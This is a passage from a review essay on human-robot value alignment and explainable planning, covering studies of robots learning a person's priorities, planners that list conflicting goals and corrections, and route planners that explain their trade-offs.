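Li and colleagues tested the algorithm in two small simulated worlds. In one, the robot helped gather ingredients for a dish that it had to identify from the person's choices. The robot estimated the person's preferences more accurately than it did with three earlier algorithms. The researchers then varied how reliably the simulated person chose her best action. When her choices were close to random, the robot's estimate never settled. When she was almost perfectly rational, she worked out the robot's estimate fastest, after about 80 steps, but the robot learned her real preferences less well than it did with a somewhat less rational person.

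A commander can know a robot scout's exact estimate of her priorities even when that estimate is wrong. To correct it, a team needs informative feedback as well as disclosure.

No people took part in these tests, and Yuan's experiment gives a reason to doubt that people could do what the simulated person does. Commanders who saw only the scouts' proposals had to infer the scouts' weights from them, and after about 15 rounds their guesses were no better than at the start. Li's most rational simulated person needed several times as many steps, though the steps in the two studies aren't really comparable.

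### A commander who cannot be wrong

The biggest limit of the scout game is that the commander's weights are correct by design, so if the scouts' estimate differs from them, the scouts are mistaken. The scouts can disclose and revise their estimate, but they have no priorities of their own to defend, so the two sides never negotiate. If the scouts find that the map is full of bombs and that putting time first looks reckless, they can report the bombs but can't argue that the commander should care more about avoiding them.

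The commander's weights also stay the same for the whole game, whereas real teams revise their priorities as they learn. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, describes alignment as a continuing process between people and machines, and concludes that researchers don't yet understand well how ongoing interaction affects it.

The design makes sense if adopting the human's priorities is always best for the team. A group led from the University of Michigan noticed that most work on value alignment assumed this, and set out to test it. In their simulated mission, a participant guides a soldier through 40 sites in a town where gunmen may be hiding. Before each site, a drone estimates the chance of a threat, and a recommender system, which the researchers call the robot, advises whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. Deploying the vehicle takes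 about 15 seconds, but a soldier who meets a threat without it loses 5 points of health. The participant decides whether to deploy it, and there is no correct way to rank health against time.

Each participant played three missions, each with a different robot. One robot kept its own weights and assumed that the participant shared them. Another learned the participant's weights to predict her behaviour, but still based its advice on its own. The third, the adaptive robot, learned her weights and adopted them. Both learning robots revised their estimates each time she followed or overruled a recommendation.

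### The starting estimate and the level of danger

How much adapting helped depended on what information the robot started with about people's priorities. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, first tested robots that had no such information with 12 engineering students, who trusted the adaptive robot most. The same four researchers then reported the test with 24 students, who may include the original 12, in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023). Average trust was 0.65 out of 1 for the adaptive robot, compared with 0.42 and 0.45 for the other two robots. Participants followed about 36 of the adaptive robot's 40 recommendations, compared with 28 or 29 for the others, and found working with it less demanding.

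Missions with the adaptive robot didn't go significantly better, even when the researchers scored each one by the participant's own priorities. The researchers think participants made much the same choices whichever robot they had, because the screen gave them enough information to decide for themselves. If so, the adaptive robot earned trust mainly by agreeing with people.

In a separate experiment with 30 students, Bhat and colleagues gave the robots a good starting estimate, calculated from earlier participants, that leaned towards saving health. The advantage of adapting disappeared, with no significant differences in trust, agreement or performance. Participants were also less willing to rely on the adaptive robot in future than on the one that did not learn (3.70 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). The researchers suspect that the adaptive robot's small adjustments made it seem unpredictable.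 If they are right, announcing each adjustment, as the scouts did, might have helped. The experiment did not test this, because its robots gave recommendations without stating their weights.

The robots that kept their well-chosen weights earned average trust of 0.71 and 0.73, higher than the adaptive robot that started without such weights. This comparison is rough because the participants were different people, but a sensible first guess seems to have earned at least as much trust as learning during the task. Yuan's scouts began with 25% on every goal, so their game is the kind in which learning can help most.

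Danger matters too. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated the same mission with artificial people who had a wide range of priorities. In the simulation an injury and a delay each cost 10 points before weighting. If $w$ is the weight on health and $P$ the chance of a threat, a robot that considers only the current site should recommend the armoured vehicle when $10wP > 10(1-w)$, or

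$$P > \frac{1-w}{w}.$$

At $w = 0.7$ this means a chance of more than 43%. At $w = 0.5$ it means more than 100%, so equal weights are not neutral here. A robot that uses them never recommends protection, however high the risk.

In the simulation, people could disagree with the robot about priorities and still trust it when threats were rare, but trust fell sharply when threats were common and a cautious person had a reckless robot. The student experiments were well towards the dangerous end, with threats at 23 of the 40 sites. If the robots there used similar penalties, those that kept their initial equal weights were giving dangerous advice, and some of the benefit of adapting came simply from avoiding that advice. The claim about rare threats rests on simulation alone and depends on a formula in which trust grows whenever the recommended action turns out at least as well for the person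 as the alternative.

In the simulation, trust was also generally very low when an extremely cautious person had an equally cautious robot, even though their priorities matched perfectly. The robot advised protection against possible danger, but the person judged the advice by the outcome, and after each empty building the precaution looked like a waste of time. Bhat and colleagues conclude that full alignment with such a person may reduce both trust and team performance. They also doubt that someone's personal values are always the best ones for the task, and suggest looking for a middle ground between adopting them and ignoring them.

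A robot on that middle ground would sometimes have to tell its commander that it disagreed with her. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo et al., 2025) gives some idea of how people might react. In the study, 17 students and researchers chose which of two words better described a set of images about human values. Two robots with talking heads then announced their own choices, and participants could keep or change their answers. When both robots disagreed with them, participants changed their answer in about one trial in four and took longer to decide.

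The researchers deliberately picked images that fitted both words, so people lost nothing by giving way. A commander with a mission to complete might be firmer. But the robots offered no reasons for their choices. If three scouts argued for their own ranking, they would have to give the commander reasons she could check. Otherwise, she might give in just because they outnumbered her.

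## A planner that shows which goals cannot be met together

Yuan's scouts and Bhat's adaptive robot tried to learn how their human partner ranked the goals. Another line of research leaves the ranking to the person. The planner works out which goals no plan can achieve together, and the person decides what to give up. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) introduced this method in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* for oversubscription planning, in which there are more goals than the available time, fuel or money allows. They assumed that people find it hard to write down their preferences in advance and instead work them out by looking at a plan, objecting to it and asking for another.

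A typical objection is "Why doesn't the plan achieve this goal?" Eifler and colleagues' method answers by identifying what every plan that achieves the goal would have to give up. In one of their examples, a rover doesn't take a photograph because any plan that included it would have to leave out both the soil and the rock data. A program could instead compare the original plan with a single alternative that achieves the goal, but the two may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the question.

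### Conflicts and corrections

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) added a chat interface to the method. Its running example is a parent with three goals: shopping ($S$), cooking dinner ($C$) and taking the children to a match ($M$). Cooking and the match both happen in the evening, so the parent can't do both.

Let $G$ be the full set of goals, and call a set of goals solvable if some plan achieves all of them. Two definitions do most of the work:

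- A minimal unsolvable subset, or conflict, is an unsolvable set $K \subseteq G$ that becomes solvable if the person drops any goal from it.
- A minimal correction set, or correction, is a set $R \subseteq G$ whose removal makes the remaining goals solvable, where removing only part of $R$ would not be enough.

The parent has one conflict, $\{C, M\}$. The full set $\{S, C, M\}$ is also unsolvable, but it isn't minimal, because shopping doesn't contribute to the conflict. The two corrections are $\{C\}$ and $\{M\}$. The paper lists the conflict as two separate sets, $\{C\}$ and $\{M\}$, apparently by mistake, since the parent can manage either activity alone.

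A person can work out the corrections from the conflicts. To make the remaining goals solvable, they have to break every conflict, and dropping any one goal in a conflict breaks it. A correction is therefore a set of goals to drop that includes at least one from each conflict and no unnecessary ones. Mathematicians call this a minimal hitting set. Finding the minimal hitting sets of the corrections gives back the conflicts.

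A larger example comes from the instructions that Fouilhé and colleagues wrote for one of their language models. It involves a girl called Alice and her parent, and has five conflicts:

- basketball, hanging out and laundry
- hanging out and lunch
- laundry and lunch
- basketball and lunch
- homework and hanging out

If the parent doesn't cook lunch, the three conflicts that include lunch disappear. The other two both include hanging out, so {lunch, hanging out} is a correction. If Alice does hang out, the plan must drop her homework and either basketball or the laundry, as well as lunch. That gives two more corrections, {lunch, homework, basketball} and {lunch, homework, laundry}. The fourth and last correction keeps lunch and drops basketball, hanging out and laundry.

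To choose among corrections, someone has to say what the goals are worth. If a person attaches a value $u(g) \ge 0$ to each goal, the best total she can reach is

$$\sum_{g \in G} u(g) \;-\; \min_{R} \sum_{g \in R} u(g),$$

where the minimum runs over all corrections. The planner supplies the list of corrections and she supplies the values. If shopping is worth 1, cooking 2 and the match 3, dropping cooking costs 2 and dropping the match costs 3. The best choice is shopping and the match, for a total of 4.

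The same list can lead two people to different choices. In a later experiment, homework and basketball were worth 3 points each, hanging out with friends 2, and lunch and laundry 1 each. With those values, the parent in the larger example should drop lunch and hanging out, which loses 3 points. But a parent who thought hanging out was worth 6 should drop lunch, homework and laundry, which loses 5 points instead of 7.

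Eifler and colleagues' program finds conflicts by starting with all the goals and using a planner to check whether they are solvable together. If they aren't, it removes one goal at a time and checks again. An unsolvable set is a conflict if removing any one of its goals makes it solvable. The program can also start with no goals and add them. Either way, the number of checks can double with each extra goal. With 30 minutes per problem, the best version found every conflict in 1,026 of 1,517 benchmark problems when the budget was a quarter of the lowest known cost of achieving all the goals. When the budget was three quarters of that cost, a different version did best, with 580. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) then introduced much faster algorithms, which Fouilhé's system uses.

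### What a person can ask

If a user demands a set of goals that cannot all be met, they can ask why, and the planner lists the conflicts among those goals. They can also ask how to fix the set, and the planner lists the corrections. If a plan exists, the user can ask four kinds of question about a goal it leaves out. In the table, the current plan includes homework, basketball and laundry, but not hanging out or lunch.

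| Question | Where the answer comes from | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why isn't Alice hanging out? | Conflicts between hanging out and goals in the plan | It clashes with homework, and with basketball and laundry together |
| What if I insist on it? | The same conflicts | The plan would lose homework, and basketball or laundry |
| Can she hang out? | The same conflicts | No |
| How can she hang out? | Corrections that keep hanging out | Give up homework and basketball, or homework and laundry |

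For the first three questions, the program takes each conflict that contains only hanging out and goals in the plan, then removes hanging out from it. This leaves {homework} and {basketball, laundry}. For "how", it takes the corrections that don't include hanging out and removes lunch, which the plan lacks anyway. Each resulting set is a complete list of what to give up to make room for hanging out. A parent who asked only "why not" might drop homework and then discover that hanging out still conflicts with doing both basketball and laundry.

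Eifler's original method handled only "why not" questions. Fouilhé and colleagues collected the other question types by interviewing future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. "Can" questions get a plain yes or no because the human planners who gave sample answers never considered giving up a goal that the plan already achieved.

The answers also include goals that the plan achieves by accident. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, tried an early version of the tool on six planning researchers, and one of them wanted to hear only about goals that the user had demanded. This seems reasonable, because otherwise the program may present something as a sacrifice when the user never cared about it.

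None of these question types covers why two goals conflict. In a delivery example from Eifler and colleagues' 2020 paper, a truck can't deliver all three of its packages with 13 units of fuel, but can with 16. A dispatcher would surely like to know that a little more fuel would solve the problem, but the program reports only that the deliveries conflict. The paper suggests searching for the smallest change that would remove a conflict, but leaves this to future work. The mountain coordinator has the same need. If the planner has no record of the spare battery in the truck, it will report a conflict between searching the valley and keeping the drone in reserve, and she can't ask what the conflict depends on.

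### Language models on either side of the planner

In Fouilhé's chat, language models translate between the person and the formal programs. The parent might type "Do I have the time to buy shoes?" A language model identifies this as a "can" question about the shopping goal, and the interface shows her this interpretation. The explanation program then finds the relevant conflicts and corrections, and a second language model writes the reply.

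Some messages take a different route. The first model answers general questions itself, such as what the parent is allowed to ask. Follow-up questions go straight to the second model, which still has the earlier conflicts and corrections. If the parent brings up a new goal, a third model writes it as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. For example, "never bring kids shopping" becomes

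$$\Box\,\neg\,\mathit{at}(\mathit{kid}, \mathit{store}),$$

which means that at every moment it is false that a kid is at the store. A fourth model suggests up to three questions after each new plan, because people in a pilot study had often struggled to think of any. All four are copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with different instructions.

Fouilhé and colleagues don't use language models for the planning itself because they consider them unreliable at complex planning tasks. That reason may not hold for long, since one of the papers they cite for it is titled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. A more lasting reason to use a formal planner is that an exhaustive search can prove that no plan exists, while a language model's failure to find a plan can't.

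If the search finishes, the list of conflicts is guaranteed to be complete and correct for the task as someone described it to the planner. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in that description, such as the missing battery, or in the language models' translations. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen questions from their experiment and found that the first model had correctly identified both the type and the topic in 91. It mostly failed by asking for a clarification it didn't need or treating a new question as a follow-up. The second mistake seems worse, since the reply would then rest on conflicts found for an earlier question. According to the paper, these failures usually just led the user to ask again.

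Nobody measured whether the replies were correct, and Fouilhé and colleagues treated the correctness of summaries as outside the scope of their paper. TalkToModel put its results into prewritten sentences so that it couldn't make up results, but here a language model chooses what to mention and how to summarise it. Its instructions restrict it to the conflicts and corrections it receives, though it may not follow them. Fouilhé and colleagues also switched off the translation of new goals during the experiment, so the translation is untested too.

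A summary can also imply a ranking that the planner doesn't have. When there are hundreds of corrections, a reply can include only a few, and the goals in those will look like the natural ones to give up. One sample reply in the researchers' instructions reads, "You have to remove some goals, like Bob hangs out." But the system doesn't rank Bob's time with his friends below other people's goals, such as doing laundry. Programs often prefer the shortest explanation, but the shortest correction is certain to lose the least value only if every goal is worth the same. For the parent who valued Alice's time with her friends at 6, the correction that removed two goals lost more value than one that removed three.

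### Do the explanations help people choose?

The main evidence comes from *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), in which Eifler, Brandao and colleagues compared people who could ask "why not" questions with people who couldn't. The study used three planning problems with 50 people per group for each, and many people took part in more than one. The first problem was about delivering packages with limited fuel, the second about a parent's afternoon, and the third about a Mars rover. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and the researchers paid a bonus for high scores. Participants had up to 30 minutes to choose which goals to enforce, look at the resulting plan and try again.

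People with explanations scored higher on average in all three problems. The difference was significant throughout in the parent's afternoon problem, and became significant after 15 minutes in the delivery problem, when people without explanations had begun to improve more slowly. It was not significant in the rover problem, which had 102 conflicts, compared with 37 in the delivery problem and 25 in the afternoon problem. People who had used the tool before did better on the rover problem than newcomers, so some of the difficulty may have come from learning to use the explanations.

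These results probably overstate the benefit of the explanations a little. The researchers removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question, and people who don't ask questions may also try less hard at the planning. The other group had no equivalent test of effort. The reported dropout rate among first-time users was 25%. The parent's afternoon result is still fairly convincing because the difference appeared early and lasted.

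Participants who received no explanations also described what they would have liked. In about 16% of the answers, they asked for the kind of information the other group had, which suggests that people find it natural to think in terms of conflicts. In another 14%, they wanted to know whether the conflict was real and asked about the rules of the task, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect.

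### Chat compared with a list of questions

Fouilhé and colleagues took it as established that the explanations help, and tested whether chat makes them more useful. They gave 131 people recruited online 15 minutes to plan a day for a parent and two children, with the parent as the only driver. The problem had 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. One group used the chat, while the other picked questions from a fixed list and got answers in template sentences.

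| | Chat | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66 | 65 |
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |

The difference in scores was not significant. The chat group asked half as many questions, but a question such as whether any other goals would fit makes the program check each remaining goal separately. Their 11.4 questions led to 41.7 checks, so they got more information with less effort.

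The chat group did rate the explanations as significantly more helpful, both for improving their plans and for making the task easier. These ratings are weak evidence that the chat helped, because fluent explanations can mislead, as in the loan study by He and colleagues. People in the chat group who asked more questions also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), a pattern that didn't appear in the group with the fixed list. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that people who engage with the chat benefit more from it. It may also be that motivated people both ask more questions and plan better.

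Many of the chat group's exchanges also involved little conversation. About 62% of the group's questions came from buttons with suggested questions, and half of the conversations ended after one question and one reply.

The problem was hard because the best plan sacrificed one of the most valuable goals. The 19 goals were worth 37 points in total, and the best plan gave up 10 of them, including the parent's drink with friends, which was worth 3 points. No goal was worth more, but the drink overlapped with the parent's own sports session and kept the parent, who was the only driver, in town. Anyone who started by securing the most valuable goals would have missed the best plan, and 19% of the answers about strategy in the 2022 study described starting that way. Only 19 of the 131 participants found the best plan.

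### What it means to leave the ranking to the person

In both experiments, the participants knew the points, but the planner and the explanation program had no access to them. Fouilhé also instructed the language models not to encourage users to share them. The method is unusual in that its planner has no ranking of the optional goals to hide or misreport. The person changes the priorities herself each time she ticks a different set of goals.

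Whoever sets up the problem can still build priorities into it. In Eifler and Hoffmann's delivery example, one package has priority, so every plan has to deliver it. The program treats this as a fixed requirement, not as a goal the user could trade away. Suppose the incident commander on the mountain had made the reserve a fixed requirement too. If the coordinator asked why the drone wasn't searching the second valley, the program would report that a search was impossible, without showing that the commander had decided the reserve mattered more. A good interface would list the fixed requirements next to the conflicts, with the name of the person who set each one.

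Because the planner leaves the ranking of goals to the user, she also has to work out which combination is best. Eifler and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 study that known algorithms could have found the best plan in the experiments if they had been given the fixed point values that participants used. The researchers argue that real preferences don't come as fixed numbers. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, a workshop version of the study by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, gives the example of a goal that seems important until it turns out to exclude many others, at which point the user may reconsider it. That is plausible, and it is the best argument for the method, but the experiments couldn't test it because participants who are paid for points have no reason to change their minds about what matters.

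The planner also treats each goal as either met or not met. The coordinator can learn that a full search and a full reserve are incompatible, but the planner will consider an eight-minute search only if somebody has entered it as a separate goal. The conflicts don't show how much of one goal she could gain by giving up some of another. The robot planner in the next section does report this.

A list of conflicts could be useful to a team because it doesn't depend on how anyone ranks the goals. Eifler and Hoffmann describe a space mission whose scientists come from different fields and must all accept the plan. The scientists could agree that two observations conflict, even if they disagree about which one to drop, and start negotiating from there. But the participants in these experiments each planned alone, so we don't yet know whether a shared list of conflicts makes such negotiations easier.

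### Suggesting a plan from the person's counterproposal

RADAR-X, a decision-support program from Arizona State University, also tries to infer what the person wants. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *RADAR-X*, demonstrate it with a fire chief planning the response to a fire in Tempe, Arizona. When the chief dislikes the program's plan, she can enter actions she expected to see. The program explains why they won't work, then uses them as clues to her preferences and suggests a new plan.

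In the example, the chief wants to deploy both small and big fire engines, and to post on social media as well as address the press. She doesn't know that the two kinds of engine can't go out together, or that the program rules out both posting and addressing the press because the post makes a separate address unnecessary. RADAR-X looks for the smallest set of facts that would show her why her proposal is impossible. One fact is enough here, so it tells her about the post and the press. This requires a model of what she already believes, which Valmeekam and colleagues assume RADAR-X has. If her proposal is possible but costs more than the program's plan, RADAR-X reports the difference and lets her insist on her proposal.

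The program can suggest a new plan in three ways. The first is to find the plan that keeps as much of her proposal as possible. In the example, this plan keeps the small engines and the press address. But she has to give up one action from each pair, so four combinations would each keep two of her four actions. The program has no information about which actions she cares about when it picks one of these combinations, and Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that it may keep the less important actions.

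The other two ways let the chief choose. RADAR-X can show her each conflict in her proposal and let her decide which action to remove, or it can list the largest combinations that would work and let her pick one. Each combination is what remains of her proposal after a minimal correction. Valmeekam and colleagues adapted both searches from Eifler's method. For two conflicts, either search took about 30 seconds. A fire chief can probably wait that long, but the time grows quickly with longer proposals.

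Treating a counterproposal as a statement of preferences is risky. The chief asked for both kinds of engine because she didn't know they were incompatible, so her proposal reflects a mistaken belief as well as a wish. Yuan's scouts had a similar weakness, since they took every rejected plan as evidence about the commander's priorities. RADAR-X handles this better when it shows the chief the conflict and asks her to resolve it, because she then chooses knowing that she can't have both.

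Valmeekam and colleagues tested the explanations, but not the plan suggestions, with 35 students. Each student chose a plan for a delivery problem and then saw a different one from the system, which looked invalid because the researchers had held back two facts. Of the 32 who requested an explanation, 20 asked why the system preferred its plan to all others, and 12 asked why it hadn't chosen theirs. The first group got both missing facts at once, and 42% accepted the plan. Among those who asked about their own plan and got the facts one at a time, 83% accepted the system's plan. The groups were small, and they may have differed from the start because the students chose which question to ask.

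## A robot planner that states what its choice gives up

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, built a planner that reports the size of its trade-offs. Their example is a robot delivering packages in an office building, which should arrive quickly, avoid hitting obstacles and keep out of areas where people are working. The quickest route may do badly on the other two goals.

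The MDP in the title is a Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations a robot can be in, the actions it can take in each, and the probability of each result. A solution, called a policy, gives an action for every situation, including those that arise when an earlier action goes wrong.

### From weights to a sentence

Sukkerd and colleagues call the properties of a plan that matter to its users "quality attributes". Travel time has a standard unit, and the planner can count expected collisions. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so a designer assigns penalties to different degrees of it. A total penalty would mean little to a user, so the explanation uses a description like "non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two".

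The planner chooses the policy with the lowest expected total cost, where the cost is a weighted sum of the attributes:

$$C = \sum_i k_i\,QA_i.$$

Each $k_i$ is a priority weight. The weights determine, for example, how many minutes a collision is worth, and different weights may lead to a different route.

To explain its choice, the program looks for alternatives that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan is better on one attribute without being worse on another. It takes the attributes one at a time. For travel time, it sets a limit below the chosen route's time and lowers the weight on time to nearly zero, since the limit now constrains it. It then keeps the other weights and plans again. If no faster plan exists, the program tells the user that the travel time is already the best possible. With three attributes, the user sees at most three alternatives.

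The program then fills in a template. Suppose a robot's chosen route takes 10 minutes and disturbs people three times, while a quieter route takes 14 minutes and disturbs them once. The explanation would read roughly: "I could reduce the disturbances from three to one by taking the quieter route instead. However, this would increase the travel time from 10 minutes to 14. I decided not to do that because the reduction in disturbances is not worth the extra time."

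The wording suggests that the robot considered the quieter route and rejected it, but the program looks for alternatives separately, to explain the choice. The explanation is still faithful to the robot's priorities, because the cost function that selected the first route ranks the second one lower.

### Working out the exchange rate

A teammate can get more from this explanation than it states. If a disturbance counts as $k$ minutes, the two routes cost $10 + 3k$ and $14 + k$. The robot prefers the first only when

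$$10 + 3k < 14 + k, \quad\text{so}\quad k < 2.$$

The break-even value is the extra time divided by the number of disturbances avoided, here 4 minutes divided by 2.

| Minutes per disturbance ($k$) | Cost of the chosen route | Cost of the quieter route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 15 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 19 | 17 |

A teammate who puts $k$ at 3 would take the quieter route. If she accepts the robot's figures for both routes, she can tell that they disagree because she counts each disturbance as at least a minute worse than the robot does. But suppose she knows that the quieter route really takes only 12 minutes. The break-even value then drops to 1, and a robot with $k = 1.5$ would switch to that route once it had the right figure, without changing its priorities.

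The program also looks for a faster alternative, which can give a lower bound on $k$. If the robot turned down a 9-minute route with five disturbances, then $10 + 3k < 9 + 5k$, so $k$ must be more than half a minute. The teammate can then work out that $k$ is between 0.5 and 2, although the template doesn't include this range.

The same calculation works on an example from Garlan's (2021) slides on this work, *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*. A robot takes a 2-minute corridor with a 5% chance of collision instead of a 1-minute corridor with a 20% chance. It accepts an extra minute to cut the chance of collision by 15 percentage points, so it must count a collision as worse than a delay of about 6.7 minutes. A second example in the slides is harder to interpret because the faster route is worse on both collisions and intrusiveness. The user can tell only that the two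 together outweigh saving a minute, so she might object to the weight on collisions when the robot was avoiding the offices.

### Could people tell when the robot's priorities differed from theirs?

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations on 106 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded seven who gave invalid answers. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel time, to treat as their own priorities. For each of three delivery plans, they then said whether it was the best available at those prices and rated their confidence from 0 to 4.

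The researchers wrote 48 of these questions. In half of them, the robot's plan was the best one for the participant. In the other half, the planner had used different, randomly chosen weights, and a better plan existed. All participants saw the proposed route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty of them also saw one to three alternatives in the template's wording, and the other 49 did not.

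The table gives the chance of a correct answer for a typical participant on a typical question, calculated from the paper's regression results.

| | Robot's priorities matched | Robot's priorities differed |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68% | 44% |
| With explanations | 89% | 75% |

Explanations raised people's probability of being correct from 44% to 75%, a factor of about 1.7. The paper describes people with explanations as 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). The effect is still large, and it appears where a team would need it most. Explanations also helped when the plan was right, so they didn't just make people more suspicious.

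Without explanations, people did slightly worse than chance when the robot's priorities differed from theirs. They didn't notice they were struggling, and their confidence was about 2.8 out of 4 whether or not the priorities matched. Garlan's slides describe this group's tendency to agree with the robot as potential overtrust. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points on average. They also helped people reject wrong advice, which explanations in the loan study by He and colleagues did not do. The difference may be that Sukkerd's participants got specific alternatives and an exact standard for judging them.

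That exact standard also makes the result hard to apply to a real team. The participants could use a calculator and had all passed a test on using the price list, but someone with a real delivery to make probably has no such list.

The study is also weaker evidence of understanding than the paper suggests. Participants without explanations had to search the map for a better route, while those with explanations could add up the costs of the routes they were shown, without thinking about the robot's priorities. Nobody had to estimate the robot's weights or predict its next choice. This problem is partly field-wide, as *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* found no comprehensive way to assess whether people understand what a robot is optimising for.

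### What the explanation can miss

The method only works if somebody has named the attributes and set the weights. If nobody modelled noise, the robot can't report that its route is noisy. Several people may also have a claim to set the weights. *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems* (Wohlrab and Garlan, 2021) addresses this problem, and Garlan's slides show the resulting tool. Each stakeholder compares the attributes two at a time, and the tool converts the answers into weights and checks whether the stakeholders agree. If they don't, it suggests ways to reach agreement, such as the end user giving safety a little more weight or persuading the safety expert to give it less. People could use such a tool to dispute a ranking before the robot sets off.

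Another weakness is that the user sees only a few alternatives. Suppose the building has two quieter routes, one of 14 minutes with two disturbances and one of 15 minutes with none. A robot with $k = 1$ still takes the 10-minute route. If the program looks for only a small reduction in disturbances, it finds the 14-minute route. The teammate who sets $k$ at 3 compares a total of 19 for the robot's route with 20 for the alternative and concludes that the robot chose well. But she never sees the 15-minute route, which is better than both by her weighting, with a total of 15.

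Because very similar plans don't help people understand a trade-off, Sukkerd and colleagues recommend looking for a larger improvement, but they don't say how large. With three or more attributes, the program still uses the robot's own weights to balance collisions against intrusiveness when it looks for a faster route, so a person who disagrees with those weights may not see the faster route she would like best.

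The weighted sum can't select the 14-minute route at any value of $k$. That route beats the 10-minute route only when $k$ is above 4, and the 15-minute route only when $k$ is below 0.5. Yet a teammate who doesn't mind two interruptions but won't accept a third would want the 14-minute route. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) calls this kind of conflict concave and notes that it needs intermediate solutions that differ from the best plans for each objective alone.

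A weighted sum can't express a limit that the robot must never cross, either. At $k = 100$, the robot would still disturb people three times to avoid a detour of more than 300 minutes. A larger $k$ only moves the point at which it gives in, and makes it accept very long detours to avoid trivial disturbances. A planner can enforce a real limit as a constraint, as this one already does when it searches for alternatives. The explanation should then tell the user that the route is forbidden, because "not worth it" would invite her to bargain over a price that doesn't exist. (The next section is about a robot with rules that forbid some trade-offs.)

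### Asking about another plan

A user who suspects the robot has left out a good option could suggest it herself. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes the usual method for answering contrastive questions about plans. The program turns the person's suggestion into a constraint, plans again under that constraint, and explains how the new plan differs from the original. Zhao and Sukkerd (2019), in *Interactive Explanation for Planning-Based Systems*, began adapting this method to planners with several objectives, and that work was still in progress in 2021. In Garlan's slides, a user suggests that the robot wait until somebody moves an obstacle, and can refine the question after seeing the consequences. Such a question would have let the teammate find the 15-minute route, if she had thought to ask about a route with no disturbances.

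Contrastive explanations don't always mention what a choice gives up. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, asked 100 people to rate seven kinds of explanation for a robot's route. People reported more understanding and trust when the robot gave a reason for a move, such as that it led to the shortest route, than when it only announced the move. Explaining only the most important moves saved time but lowered both ratings. The reasons were all advantages, so a person could have rated an explanation highly without learning what anyone gave up for that route.

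The comparison can also give only a ranking of the options. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs that choose actions from a tree of goals and plans. One such agent gets coffee from a staff kitchen. When asked why it fetched its own staff card, it gives six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of her office. When asked why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, it gives two reasons: it had a card, and it prefers its own to somebody else's.

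Winikoff calls the second kind of reason a "valuing". In the basic version, the program infers it from the choice. If an alternative was available and the agent didn't take it, the program concludes that the agent valued it less. A teammate learns which option the agent preferred, but not how strongly or what would reverse the preference. An agent that always puts safety first and one that only slightly preferred the safer option would give the same explanation.

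Winikoff's test with people gave some evidence that they preferred the contrastive answers and trusted the system more after reading them. But explaining had no clear benefit over not explaining, and a full explanation was sometimes worse than none. Shorter answers to the question a person actually asked seem safer.

### Recovering priorities from behaviour

Sukkerd's program can look up the weights and plan again with different ones. Many robots have no model that would let them do this because they learned their policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much of a numerical reward as it can. The policy is often a neural network that turns each situation into an action. Its designers may know what weights they used in the reward, but the network doesn't contain a list of them, and its behaviour may not match them. *Intention-aware policy graphs*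 (2024) notes that trained agents sometimes take actions that serve none of the goals under consideration, which may be left over from exploration during training.

Designers with several objectives often train a set of policies, each with a different trade-off, and let the user compare their results and pick one. According to *TREX* (2026), the few explanation methods for such policies mostly help with this choice and offer little insight into the behaviour that produces a trade-off. To explain that behaviour, TREX links trade-offs to recurring patterns in what the policy does. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles* estimates how each recorded run in the training data influenced what the policy learned under different weightings of the objectives. Both could help an engineer, but a teammate would still need somebody to work out from the results what the robot gave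 up.

*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026), a three-page account of doctoral research from the AAMAS conference, proposes inferring an agent's priorities by watching what it does. The method starts with a policy graph, which records how often the agent took each action in each situation and what happened next. An analyst then lists goals the agent might have, such as changing lanes or avoiding a collision. The agent's "intention" towards a goal is the probability, estimated from the graph, that the agent will go on to achieve that goal.

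An agent might have a low probability of reaching a goal because it isn't pursuing that goal or because it can't reach it. Montese therefore adds "potential intention", the highest probability the agent could attain if it chose every action to serve that goal. Suppose a self-driving car has a 10% chance of completing a lane change. If its potential intention is also 10%, the road is probably blocked. If it is 90%, the car could have changed lanes but did something else, which suggests that another goal took priority. In Montese's own example, a second car cuts in and the self-driving car brakes hard. Montese aims to explain that the car first meant to change lanes safely, then put safety first when it detected the other vehicle.

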